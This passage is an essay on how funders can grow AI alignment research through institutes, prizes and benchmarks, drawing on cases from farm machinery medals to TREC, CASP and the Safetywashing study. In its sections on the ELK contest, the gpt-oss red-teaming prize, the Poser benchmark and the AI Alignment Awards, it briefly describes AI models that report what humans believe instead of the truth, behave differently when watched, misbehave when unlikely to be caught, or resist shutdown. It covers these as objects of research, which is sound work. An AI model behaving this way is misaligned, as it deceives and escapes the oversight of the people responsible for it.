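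Coefficient Giving's other new bet on mathematicians is much smaller, an initial $10 million for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto co-founded the institute and will be its scientific director. In July 2026, soon after winning the Fields Medal, he announced a move to OpenAI. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he thought at the time that the best place to work on AI safety was inside an AI lab. Less than six weeks later he announced the independent institute, which, according to Hemmadi (2026), will develop methods for measuring the risks of AI precisely.

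The institute will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, near many AI companies and safety organisations. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes it as something like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures that teach newcomers what researchers already know. Meetings like these helped several of the older fields to grow. The institute's first full research semester starts in January 2027, so there is nothing to evaluate yet.

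It will also compete for people. Researchers from cryptography and other fields have founded another nonprofit, RESI, which aims to define safety precisely and then design AI systems that provably achieve it. Money for alignment theory is now arriving quickly, mostly from one foundation, so funders who concluded from Arb's 2025 figures that the field needed money have reason to reassess. The scarcer resource is probably experienced theorists who can teach the newcomers.

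Tsimerman's institute plans to publish through blogs and lecture notes when peer review would be too slow, and he says its members aren't interested in credit. A Fields Medallist can easily forgo credit, but a mathematician who is two years past a doctorate and needs a permanent job will have to show hiring committees papers in journals they recognise, and a year of excellent blog posts may not count for much. The institute can publish results quickly and still produce journal papers if it pays people for long enough to write them.

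## When prizes help

The funders in the last section had to choose people before seeing what they would produce. With a prize, a funder can choose afterwards. It can offer an inducement prize for reaching a goal and keep the money if nobody reaches it, or give a recognition prize for work already done.

Economists have written a lot of theory about prizes, but a review by the research group Rethink Priorities found little quantitative evidence on how prizes affect innovation, even though the money on offer has grown exponentially since 1970.

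### What an inducement prize needs

According to The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023), science policy specialist Thomas Kalil argues that prizes suit fairly concrete goals that nobody knows how to reach. The funder doesn't have to guess which researcher or method is best. Entrants gain nothing by exaggerating their chances, as grant applicants might, because they are paid only if they succeed. Small groups that would never apply to a government agency can also take part.

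A prize can work only if the funder can state the goal and check whether someone has reached it. For example, mathematicians could check a proof that an honest AI debater can always beat a dishonest one, but the funder would first have to write down the exact statement to prove, including what the judge can do and how much computing power each debater gets. In a new theory, finding the right statement is often most of the work. The funder will pay for a trivial proof if the statement is too weak, and nobody can win the prize if the statement is false.

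*A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes*, by Galasso, Virag and Mitchell, starts from the difficulty of specifying everything in advance. If a prize pays only for fuel economy, entrants have little reason to build a comfortable car. Sponsors of large prizes often let winners keep their patents, so winners can still earn more later from a more attractive product. Alignment work that companies can't profit from doesn't bring in this extra income, so the prize rules have to cover every quality the sponsor wants.

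A prize also needs many possible solvers. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, summarises a study of 9,661 software contests by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani. When more people entered, the average entrant did worse, probably because each had less chance of winning. But on problems that needed knowledge from several fields, having more entrants made an exceptionally good entry more likely, and the funder needs only one. Arb found five to ten people working on proofs about safety methods. If they are the only people who could solve a problem, it is simpler to give them grants. A prize makes more sense if the solver might be a complexity theorist who has never heard of alignment.

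Finally, entrants have to fund their own work. A professor with a free month can do that, but a student with rent to pay often can't, and neither can a team that needs $200,000 of computing power before it can start.

### The entrant's sum

Suppose a funder offers $100,000 for solving a problem in the theory of AI debate, and 50 equally good people enter. Each has a 2% chance of winning, so entering is worth $2,000 on average. A researcher on $100,000 a year earns that in about a week.

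If a serious attempt takes three months, it costs each entrant $25,000 in time. On money alone, a $100,000 prize is worth pursuing only with at least a one-in-four chance of winning, so it would support only four entrants with equal chances. The prize would have to be $1.25 million to justify 50 attempts.

People still enter contests like this. Reputation, the hope of a job, or an interest in learning the subject can make up for the missing $23,000. Other entrants may already have most of the answer. Someone who needs a week to write up an old result, and has a 10% chance of winning, would win $10,000 on average for about $2,000 of work. The prize is therefore most attractive to people who had already done most of the research without it.

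A prize can look very good to the funder, because $100,000 in grants would pay for four of these three-month projects, whereas the same amount offered as a prize might attract 50. But at the grant rate, 50 projects would take $1.25 million worth of work, and the entrants would supply $1.15 million of that in unpaid time. They might otherwise have spent some of that time on alignment, so a funder who cares about the whole field should count it too.

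The larger $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight followed the same pattern. Its 26 teams spent more than $100 million in total, or about $4 million each, while the prize money averaged less than $400,000 per team.

How the funder divides the money also matters. In an experiment by Graff Zivin and Lyons, entrants designed software for sharing medical equipment between small clinics in Mexico. Some competed for a single $15,000 prize and others for ten prizes totaling $15,000. About a third of each group submitted something, and average quality was similar, but the single prize produced more novel entries. The difference came almost entirely from teams, whose projects were about 25% more novel under the single prize. A funder who wants a radical idea might therefore prefer one large prize, but a funder who wants newcomers to try the subject has a reason to offer many small prizes.

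### Medals for farm machinery

The most detailed statistics on inducement prizes come from farm machinery. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a national show almost every year from 1839 to 1939. It announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, often on working farms. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compares the prizes offered in 12 categories of technology with the number of entries and British patents.

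A simple comparison could mislead, because the society might have offered prizes in categories where inventors were already making progress. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Inventions were unlikely to follow the same cycle by chance, so these years give the best evidence.

During the rotation, each extra medal on offer was associated with 8% more patents in that category, and each gold medal was associated with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no significant effect on patents. The effect on entries was clearer. Doubling the number of cash prizes brought 23% more entrants (33% in Challenge Works' summary of the published version), but making each prize larger didn't attract more.

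The cash prize was only about a third of the price of one winning machine. The society's approval was worth more to manufacturers, because they could advertise it to farmers.

Brunt and colleagues also checked whether prizes merely pulled inventors away from other categories. Inventors who appeared repeatedly were not significantly more likely to switch categories when the society announced a prize in another one. Inventors may still have delayed inventions until a year when their category had a prize, or patented more because they were about to show their machines in public. The study is good evidence that prizes attract entrants, but its evidence that they increase invention is weaker because it depends on 17 years of data and a handful of gold medals.

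Running a prize competition can cost much more than the prizes themselves. In the 1870s the society offered roughly five to ten awards a year, and the average cash prize was about £50, so the prizes came to perhaps £500 a year at most. By an 1878 estimate, the trials cost £2,000 a year.

The Royal Society of Arts initially refused prizes to patented inventions and had trouble attracting the best ones. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economic historian Zorina Khan finds that inventors with something valuable to sell typically patented it and ignored the prizes. Few people can patent an alignment theorem, but a gifted researcher who could earn $1 million at an AI company also has a better option than a small prize.

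### Cars for a prize

In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for practical cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They observed events, surveyed the teams and interviewed entrants and organisers.

The contest drew 111 teams with 136 vehicles. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), the teams together spent far more than the prize was worth, and three of them each spent more than they could have won. Many teams told the researchers that winning wasn't an important motive. They wanted publicity, new markets or fun, which fits the entrant's calculation.

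The organisers had planned one class of vehicle and one race but ended up with two divisions and two additional races. *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014), which draws on the same contest, lists writing the rules as the first difficulty because it takes technical knowledge. Changing the rules midway is sometimes necessary but can be unfair to teams that have already spent their money. None of the three winning vehicles became a mass-market car.

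DARPA's races for driverless vehicles had a much larger effect. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the fastest team to cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered less than eight. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race in October 2005, and five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, with Stanford's winning. In 2007 the vehicles had to drive around a mock town in traffic, and DARPA gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance to help them prepare.

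Many of the entrants kept working on self-driving cars. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that had won in 2007. Sigurdson's doctoral thesis, which Challenge Works summarises, found that taking part in the 2005 race led to a lasting 31% increase in new research collaborations, especially between disciplines.

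The races had advantages that a neglected alignment problem may lack, and a single contest judged by email has none of them. DARPA had supported robotics at American universities for decades, so the teams already had students and laboratories. They met at the same place three times in less than four years and could see each other's vehicles succeed or crash. Afterwards, a rich company wanted to hire them.

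### Prizes for work already done

Recognition prizes might attract people to a subject by making it look important. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, tested this with 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked the awards to 11,539 topics on which the winners had each published at least ten papers. They then matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the ten years before the award, on measures such as papers, citations and new authors.

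Ten years after the prize, the winning topics had 40% more papers and 33% more citations than the matched topics. They also attracted 37% more newcomers, nearly half of whom were at the start of their careers, and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists. But only about 60% of the winning topics grew faster than their own matches, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Jin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that prizes cause growth. Two topics can grow at the same rate for ten years even though experts know that one has just had a breakthrough. If a prize committee rewards that topic, the breakthrough could explain both the prize and the later growth, and matching topics on past growth can't rule this out. More research funding probably doesn't explain the growth, at least in the 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, where funding stayed about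 the same after the prize.

Growth was strongest after prizes for recent work and had only a small association with prize money. If prizes do cause some of the growth, a funder could get most of the benefit from a modest, well-publicised award. But the effect would be small in a tiny field. The learning-theoretic agenda had six outputs in Arb's review, so 40% growth would add only two or three. Prizes that recognise existing work also can't help where nobody has done good work yet.

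### The alignment prizes

Alignment funders have run several prizes since 2017. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a software security contest, is a useful comparison because it had a far larger budget and a different design.

| Prize | Task | Entries | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | Publish new work on alignment | More than 40 in the first round, 10 in the fourth | About $60,000 |
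| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | Train an AI model to report what it knows | 197 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Find tasks that larger language models do worse | Just under 100 | $55,000 of a possible $250,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | Stop AI from learning the wrong goal or resisting shutdown | More than 100 | Seven main prizes, all far below the $100,000 maximum |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | Build AI that finds and fixes software flaws | About 40 teams | $29.5 million |

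The Alignment Research Center, then a nonprofit with two researchers, ran the prize for eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might hack the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it has been stolen. The AI may know the diamond is gone, so the task is to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the AI knows.

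People have to supply the correct answers for training, and they can do that only when they can tell what happened. In those cases, an honest reporter and one that has learned to predict what a person watching the camera would believe both answer correctly. Their answers differ only when the camera footage misleads everyone, and then people can't correct the dishonest reporter.

The Alignment Research Center asked entrants to propose training methods, then looked for situations in which they would fail. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a method that survived every published counterexample, and $50,000 for one that was new to the centre and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. Several people suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers changed with the real situation even when the camera picture stayed the same. The centre replied that a dishonest reporter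 could pass this test by varying its answers at random.

A newer contest had a task that was easier to judge. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 through the competition website Kaggle for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. Eligible flaws included deception, cheating on tasks, and behaving differently during tests. This task suits a prize well because a flaw can be hard to find but fairly easy to demonstrate, and entrants didn't need access to an unreleased model.

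### Whether the prizes produced good ideas

The ELK contest produced fewer new ideas than its 197 proposals might suggest. The Alignment Research Center says that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. The largest award was $20,000, and nobody solved the problem. The payout averaged about $1,400 per proposal, so the contest was a cheap way to learn that many intelligent people would try the same approaches.

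The Inverse Scaling Prize gave out 11 third prizes of $5,000 and none of its larger awards. One winning task asked a model to finish a well-known saying with a word other than the usual one. Larger models did worse because they had memorised the saying better. Researchers at Google then tried the 11 tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computation. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks, and on six it had begun to recover in the largest model. The contest had found real failures, but they were worrying because they seemed to get worse as models grew, and many of them didn't keep doing so.

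The best-known result of the AI Alignment Prize is probably Scott Garrabrant's list of four ways a measure can stop working once somebody tries to maximise it. Garrabrant was already a full-time alignment researcher, so the prize may have done little more than encourage him to write the list up. Another winner, Alexander Turner, had developed his idea over several months for an internship application and a statistics project.

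The clearest success from the AI Alignment Awards is a set of theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They describe conditions under which an AI agent with fairly ordinary preferences will try to cause or prevent its own shutdown. Designers can use them to see which of those conditions to avoid. On this record, alignment prizes have sometimes produced good papers but no breakthroughs, and it is hard to say which papers would have been written without the prize.

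### Whether they found good people

Prizes have a better record at finding people. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains that the contest existed mostly to find possible employees for the Alignment Research Center. Jacob Hilton, one of the first winners, is now the center's executive director, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. For an organisation that small, finding a future director could justify much of the $274,000. But Hilton had already worked on learning from human feedback at OpenAI, so the prize didn't bring him into alignment.

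Sam Marks's career is stronger evidence that the contest could spot talent early. He was a doctoral student in mathematics when he won $20,000, the largest award listed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Three years later he led the Anthropic study in which investigators tried to diagnose a deliberately misaligned model. Turner and Thornley also stayed in the field, and Thornley later designed and tested ways to train agents that don't resist shutdown.

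These are the memorable successes from more than 400 entries across the four prizes. Some winners would have become alignment researchers anyway. But one newcomer, who had joined the LessWrong forum about a month earlier, commented on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award made them want to try harder. To find out how common that was, someone would have to compare the careers of people who narrowly won with those of people who narrowly lost. Nobody seems to have done this, though it would cost very little.

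Contest judges look at the work before the CV, so a contest can find people whom an ordinary funding call would miss. Challenge Works describes a study of 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve themselves and then posted publicly. Outsiders solved about 30% of them, and people from other fields were the most likely to win. This is encouraging for alignment, but the companies had already written the problems as clear, separate tasks.

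### Whether communities followed

None of the alignment prizes clearly created a research community. Participation in the AI Alignment Prize fell over time, and the organisers ended it after the fourth round. Vanessa Kosoy won a first prize in 2018 for the learning-theoretic agenda and has continued to work on it, but seven years later Arb could find only three people working on it.

The ELK contest came closest, since other groups took up its question. One was the nonprofit EleutherAI, which built models that give false answers in certain contexts and tested ways of recovering the truth from the models' internal numbers. But the Alignment Research Center had published a long and unusually clear report on the problem just before the contest, and the report might have attracted these groups without prize money.

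The centre helped entrants build on each other's work. When it received several similar proposals, it could publish the idea with a counterexample, and later entries had to address both. Most contests give people a reason to keep their best ideas secret until the deadline, but a new community needs people to share them. Entrants also disperse when a contest ends, and the prize gives them no reason to keep working on the problem unless the funder offers them a workshop, a grant or another round.

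### Rewarding what is easy to judge

The main criticism of prizes is that they pull people toward questions with clear answers. A funder can count the software flaws an AI system finds more easily than it can score a better definition of honesty, even if the definition matters more. Companies already have reasons to work on problems with quick, measurable results, so a badly chosen prize could send even more people to the less neglected part of alignment.

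Expert judges can reward progress that no formula would capture. They did this in the ELK contest and in the 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, where Open Philanthropy paid $50,000 each for two essays that challenged common views about AI. One argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

Judging has drawbacks, though. The Alignment Research Center admits that it made many fuzzy decisions and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. If each proposal took two hours to read and answer, 197 of them took one person nearly ten weeks, at an organisation with two researchers. Judges may also prefer ideas close to their own, which is a serious problem if the funder wants a different approach.

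Staged awards help with another weakness of prizes, the cost of entering. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA first gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part. Seven teams then won $2 million each in the 2024 semifinal, money that paid for another year's work, and the top three shared $8.5 million in August 2025. AI companies let the teams use their models for free. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

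DARPA paid out nearly three quarters of the money before the final, so the contest was closer to a series of competitive grants than to a traditional prize. The early payments let teams without rich backers compete. The finalists also had to release their systems as open source, so other researchers could build on them. But DARPA had a clear test of success at every stage. A funder of alignment theory could stage payments the same way but would still need experts to decide who had made progress.

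The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize for mutual security inspections avoids the judging problem, because outsiders can confirm whether the inspections took place. But it has few possible winners, and even the maximum award is a small sum for a leading AI lab. The publicity and the labs' own interest in safety will probably matter more than the money.

For a neglected problem with few known specialists, a small judged contest could be the first stage of a grant programme. A funder with $1 million could offer 20 awards of $5,000 for partial progress and publish a list of failed approaches so that people don't repeat them. It could then invite the best entrants to a workshop and spend most of the remaining $900,000 on salaries of $100,000 a year, enough for two or three of them to work on the problem for three years.

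## Benchmarks that started research fields

A benchmark can keep a group working on the same task for decades, because the data and scoring stay available and each team has a result to beat. Text search, image recognition and protein structure prediction all grew around shared tests, which cost little compared with the research that depended on them. Most people who entered the alignment prizes, by contrast, had no reason to meet again after the judging.

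### The common task method

The usual recipe, known as the common task method, has four steps:

1. A sponsor picks a task and publishes training data, meaning examples with the right answers attached. For speech recognition, these are recordings with transcripts.
2. The sponsor keeps back a second batch of examples, the test set, so that no competitor can see the answers.
3. Each team submits its system or its answers to a neutral scorer, who grades every entry by the same formula.
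4. The teams meet, usually once a year, to compare scores and explain what they tried.

The hidden test set matters most. A program that has memorised 10,000 recordings will transcribe them perfectly but may fail on the next one, so testing whether it recognises speech requires new recordings.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a modern benchmark consists of a prediction problem, a split between training and test data, a scoring formula and a public leaderboard. A leaderboard is much cheaper than a meeting, but losing teams can't learn from it why the winner won, and it doesn't help researchers find collaborators.

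The method grew out of a loss of trust. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American research on machine translation and decided that researchers fell too easily for what he called "glamor and deceit". Government support then almost vanished for years. By the late 1980s DARPA's managers were answering critics like Pierce by setting common tasks in speech and language. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, held the test data and scored the results.

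A manager who used this method could judge progress without having to judge a theory of grammar. If the error rate fell from 20% to 15% on recordings that no team had heard, something had improved. If it stayed at 20% for three years, the manager could stop paying. The linguist Mark Liberman, who has written much of this history, says error rates in such programmes tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they reach a floor set by the task and the data. At 10% a year, an error rate of 40% drops to about 14% in a decade. Sponsors need exact scores to notice this progress because most of the steps are small.

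In an abstract for the 2011 AAAS meeting, a large American science conference, Liberman described the method as a guard against fraud that turned out to be more important for helping new teams enter the field and everyone learn quickly what worked.

DARPA paid for so much of the research that it could require teams to take part, which most alignment funders can't do. It also needed a steady supply of data. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the Linguistic Data Consortium started in 1992 to provide it. A foundation with $1 million can't order anyone to use its benchmark, so it has to offer something researchers already want, such as data they couldn't afford to collect.

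### Searching text

In the early 1990s, the largest test collection in common use among text search researchers had about 12,000 documents, far fewer than a real search system might have to handle, and research groups measured success in different ways. Donna Harman of NIST was building a much bigger collection for DARPA. She persuaded the agency to release it and proposed a workshop where researchers could compare their methods.

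The first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), held in 1992, used about 750,000 documents. Each test collection also included queries and a record of which documents human judges considered relevant to each query. TREC later added tracks for subjects such as video, spam and legal records.

NIST paid for an economic study of the programme. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, put the cost of running it from 1991 to 2009 at $29 million in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year. They asked researchers what TREC's data, methods and workshops had been worth to them. After discounting, each dollar spent on the programme had produced $3.35 in benefits to the organisations that replied, or $5.07 including estimated benefits to similar organisations that didn't reply.

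These ratios are rough because they depend on 93 American respondents, nearly all of whom used TREC's data, putting a dollar value on something they had received almost for free. But the 28 who worked at companies came from firms that accounted for 58% of American corporate spending on search research, so the survey reached the main beneficiaries. The ratios also leave out the benefits to people who use search engines.

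Rowe and colleagues tried to estimate that wider benefit too. Respondents guessed that people could find things on the web 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999 and credited TREC with about a third of the improvement. The resulting estimate of up to 3.15 billion hours saved deserves little weight because it multiplies one guess by another. Better evidence comes from a team that ran each year's version of its SMART search system on the original 1992 collection. The system improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year between 1992 and 1997, though nobody knows how fast it would have improved without TREC.

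Companies had little reason to build a shared test collection themselves, since it is useful for comparisons only if rivals use it too. NIST could provide one as a neutral party.

TREC also helped form a research community. Two thirds of the 61 academics in the survey believed it had led more students to take graduate degrees in the subject, and 84% thought students who attended had better job prospects. Respondents valued the test collections more than the workshops. Among people who had used each, 85% called the collections very important to their research, compared with 55% for the workshops. After about 2000, web search companies worked with far larger collections than TREC could offer, and its influence on web search research declined.

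### Recognising images

ImageNet had a more dramatic effect, but on an existing research community. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released this collection of labelled photographs in 2009, and it grew to 14 million images. From 2010 to 2017, they and others ran a yearly contest on part of it, with 1,000 categories of object. A program could make five guesses at the category of each test image.

Hinton and his students won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with a neural network now called AlexNet. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that result as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning. In 2013, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference on deep learning.

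The Canadian programme had kept these researchers in touch while their subject was unpopular. ImageNet let them show that their methods worked on a task other people already cared about. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that without such benchmarks the stigma around deep learning might have lasted many more years. He may overstate the delay, since faster chips would also have helped neural networks on other tasks. But a theoretical argument would probably not have converted so many sceptics in a year.

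An alignment funder could do the same for an unpopular method by including it in a test that the method's critics accept. If the method's supporters design the test, critics can attribute a ten-percentage-point win to the test's design rather than to the method.

### Predicting protein structures

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) began in 1994 and takes place every two years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists wanted to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Laboratories that have just determined a protein's shape by experiment, or are about to, give CASP the sequence and withhold the shape. Modelling groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result.

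This test set is unusually secure because nobody has published the answers when the teams make their predictions. Laboratories also keep working out new structures, which provide new test cases.

Progress was slow for many years, then very fast. According to CASP's organisers, in 2018 research teams correctly computed the folds of most proteins for the first time, and by 2020 many predictions were about as accurate as experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold led the field in both years, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry. Predictions for groups of proteins that bind together became much more accurate in 2022, but the 2024 results suggested a plateau in some areas.

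The contest cost little for what it achieved. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2023), a record of the main grant, lists an award of $638,990 for that year, and about 100 research groups take part. At that rate, each two-year round costs about $13,000 per group. The grant covers only organising and scoring. The teams found their own money and trained their systems on a public archive of protein structures that had taken experimental biologists decades to fill. A funder without such an archive should expect to pay far more.

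CASP depended on a single grant, and its public funding lapsed when that grant ended on 31 May 2025, less than eight months after the Nobel announcement. The contest survived, and in 2026 its organisers were asking laboratories for proteins to use in a 17th round. They planned to expand into harder problems, including proteins that switch between several shapes, and structures that combine protein with RNA or DNA.

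Other biologists have copied CASP's design. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, which asks teams to predict how a cell responds to genetic changes. According to The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, the challenge's organisers wanted to define the task as clearly as CASP had defined protein structure prediction. Scientists still disagree about whether a virtual cell is feasible, so an alignment funder would face a situation more like this contest than like the mature version of CASP.

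### What a popular benchmark pushes aside

Once a benchmark succeeds, researchers may pay too little attention to anything it doesn't measure. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied which datasets machine learning papers used from 2015 to 2020. Researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. Many of the datasets they used had been built for a different task, and a few elite institutions had introduced most of the popular ones.

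*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) shows how unevenly researchers use benchmarks. In computer vision, 5% of the datasets accounted for as many papers as the other 95%. In language processing, the top 10% accounted for as many as the other 90%. Based on this record, a funder who pays for a new benchmark should expect few people to use it.

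Some concentration on shared benchmarks is useful, because methods tested on different data are hard to compare. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that AI research went much too far. Most sciences judge work by peer review and citation, which leave room for several standards at once, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanation. When a field mainly rewards the top benchmark score, the safest career is to make small improvements to a proven method. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises them as arguing that several other approaches to machine learning faded soon after deep learning took off around 2014, partly because the popular benchmarks suited methods that improve with more data and computing power.

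It is hard to know how much of this the benchmarks caused. Researchers might have dropped the older methods anyway, since deep learning also proved more useful outside the contests. Machine learning also had a different orthodoxy before 2012, and a benchmark helped to end it. The danger for a young alignment problem is that everybody will adopt the first convenient measure before anyone knows whether it captures what matters. A funder can reduce that risk by paying for two tests that define the problem differently, and by funding some work that neither test can score.

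### Benchmarks for AI safety

Several funders have tried this approach in AI safety. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks measuring how well AI agents built on language models could carry out consequential real-world tasks. The main use of these benchmarks is to warn governments and companies if agents suddenly become good at, for example, breaking into computer networks. But a company can also use such a benchmark as a target, so the same grant may help it build more capable agents.

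The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, paid for safety benchmarks after they were built. It offered $250,000 in its SafeBench competition and announced eight winners in 2025. The three that received $50,000 each tested hacking ability, hidden triggers planted in language models, and whether AI agents obey malicious instructions in the material they read.

One of the smaller awards went to Poser, a benchmark much closer to the core of alignment. It consists of pairs of models, one that always behaves well and one that misbehaves when it is unlikely to get caught. A researcher has to find the bad model in each pair by examining the models' internal workings, using only inputs on which both behave identically. This gives people who study concealed goals a clear task with known answers. The $20,000 award would cover a student for about ten weeks, so it may have drawn attention to the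 benchmark but couldn't have paid for much further work on it.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in 2024, has more obviously shaped a line of research. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The paper introducing it also presented a method of unlearning, which tries to remove such knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. Other researchers could then test rival methods on the same questions. A good method should lower a model's score toward the 25% expected from guessing, with little loss on ordinary tests.

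Researchers soon found that models that had apparently forgotten the dangerous material could often answer the questions again after a little retraining, so the unlearning methods had hidden much of the knowledge without deleting it. The benchmark still helped, because everyone could see which methods failed this way, but anyone who looked only at the original score would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Unlearning is mainly a protection against misuse, so WMDP shows that a benchmark can start work on a neglected safety problem, though not necessarily on one in alignment.

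### Whether a safety score measures safety

Another way for a safety benchmark to mislead is to reward general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study led by the Center for AI Safety, checked how often this happens. Their method has three steps:

1. Give a varied set of models the same tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reading and common sense. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests and, for their main results, 26 chat models.
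2. Combine the results into one score per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results that varies most between models. That one number captured about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by this score and by the safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the rankings. A figure of 100% means that the order is identical, and −100% means it is exactly reversed.

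The paper arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer. Pairs of ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of about 68%, so a safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with ability tests adds little information beyond them. The paper treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in scalable oversight experiments | 89% |
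| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in scalable oversight experiments | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to bypass safety training | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
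| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A company could raise these scores by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Researchers can do something similar in grant applications, since they can honestly report a higher TruthfulQA score for a project that makes models more accurate.

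Small details of scoring can make a large difference. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, can be split into two parts, where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right:

average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 99% confident but right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Among chat models, the Brier ranking had a 96% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used only the calibration part, the correlation was 20%.

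Their results include ETHICS, which the centre's director helped to create, so they don't seem to have protected their own work. But the figures are imprecise. Even with 26 unrelated models, a true correlation of zero would often show up as plus or minus 20% by chance, and many of these models belonged to the same few families. The gap between 33% and 82% is probably real, but the gap between 33% and the 40% cutoff is too small to be meaningful.

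Ren and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they describe scalable oversight research as largely repackaged work on general ability. GPQA and QuALITY are sets of hard questions on which people run oversight experiments. A model's own score on them shows how much it knows, and shouldn't be expected to show how well a weaker judge can supervise it. A fair test of an oversight method keeps the model the same and measures how much the method helps the judge. Ren and colleagues reply that this kind of convention is weak, because later researchers ignore it once a score becomes popular. That is a good reason to build the comparison into the benchmark's scoring, but it isn't evidence against the research.

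### Choosing a benchmark for a neglected problem

The correlation test helps funders identify where a grant would add little, a point Ren and colleagues make only in general terms. AI companies spend enormous sums on making models more capable, so if a safety score rises with capability, they will raise it anyway.

Suppose a funder wants a benchmark for AI debate. It could give a weak judge 200 difficult questions, first alone and then with the help of a debate. If the judge gets 55% right alone and 70% with the debate, the method scores 15 points. The funder could repeat this with about 25 debating models of very different ability and see how the score changes:

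- If the gain grows steadily with ability, ordinary progress will probably improve debate, and the money may do more good elsewhere.
- If the gain has no clear relation to ability, the benchmark may have found a separate property, or it may just be noisy. Running it twice on the same models would help to distinguish these.
- If the gain shrinks as models improve, perhaps because dishonest debaters become more persuasive, the problem is getting worse and deserves attention soon.

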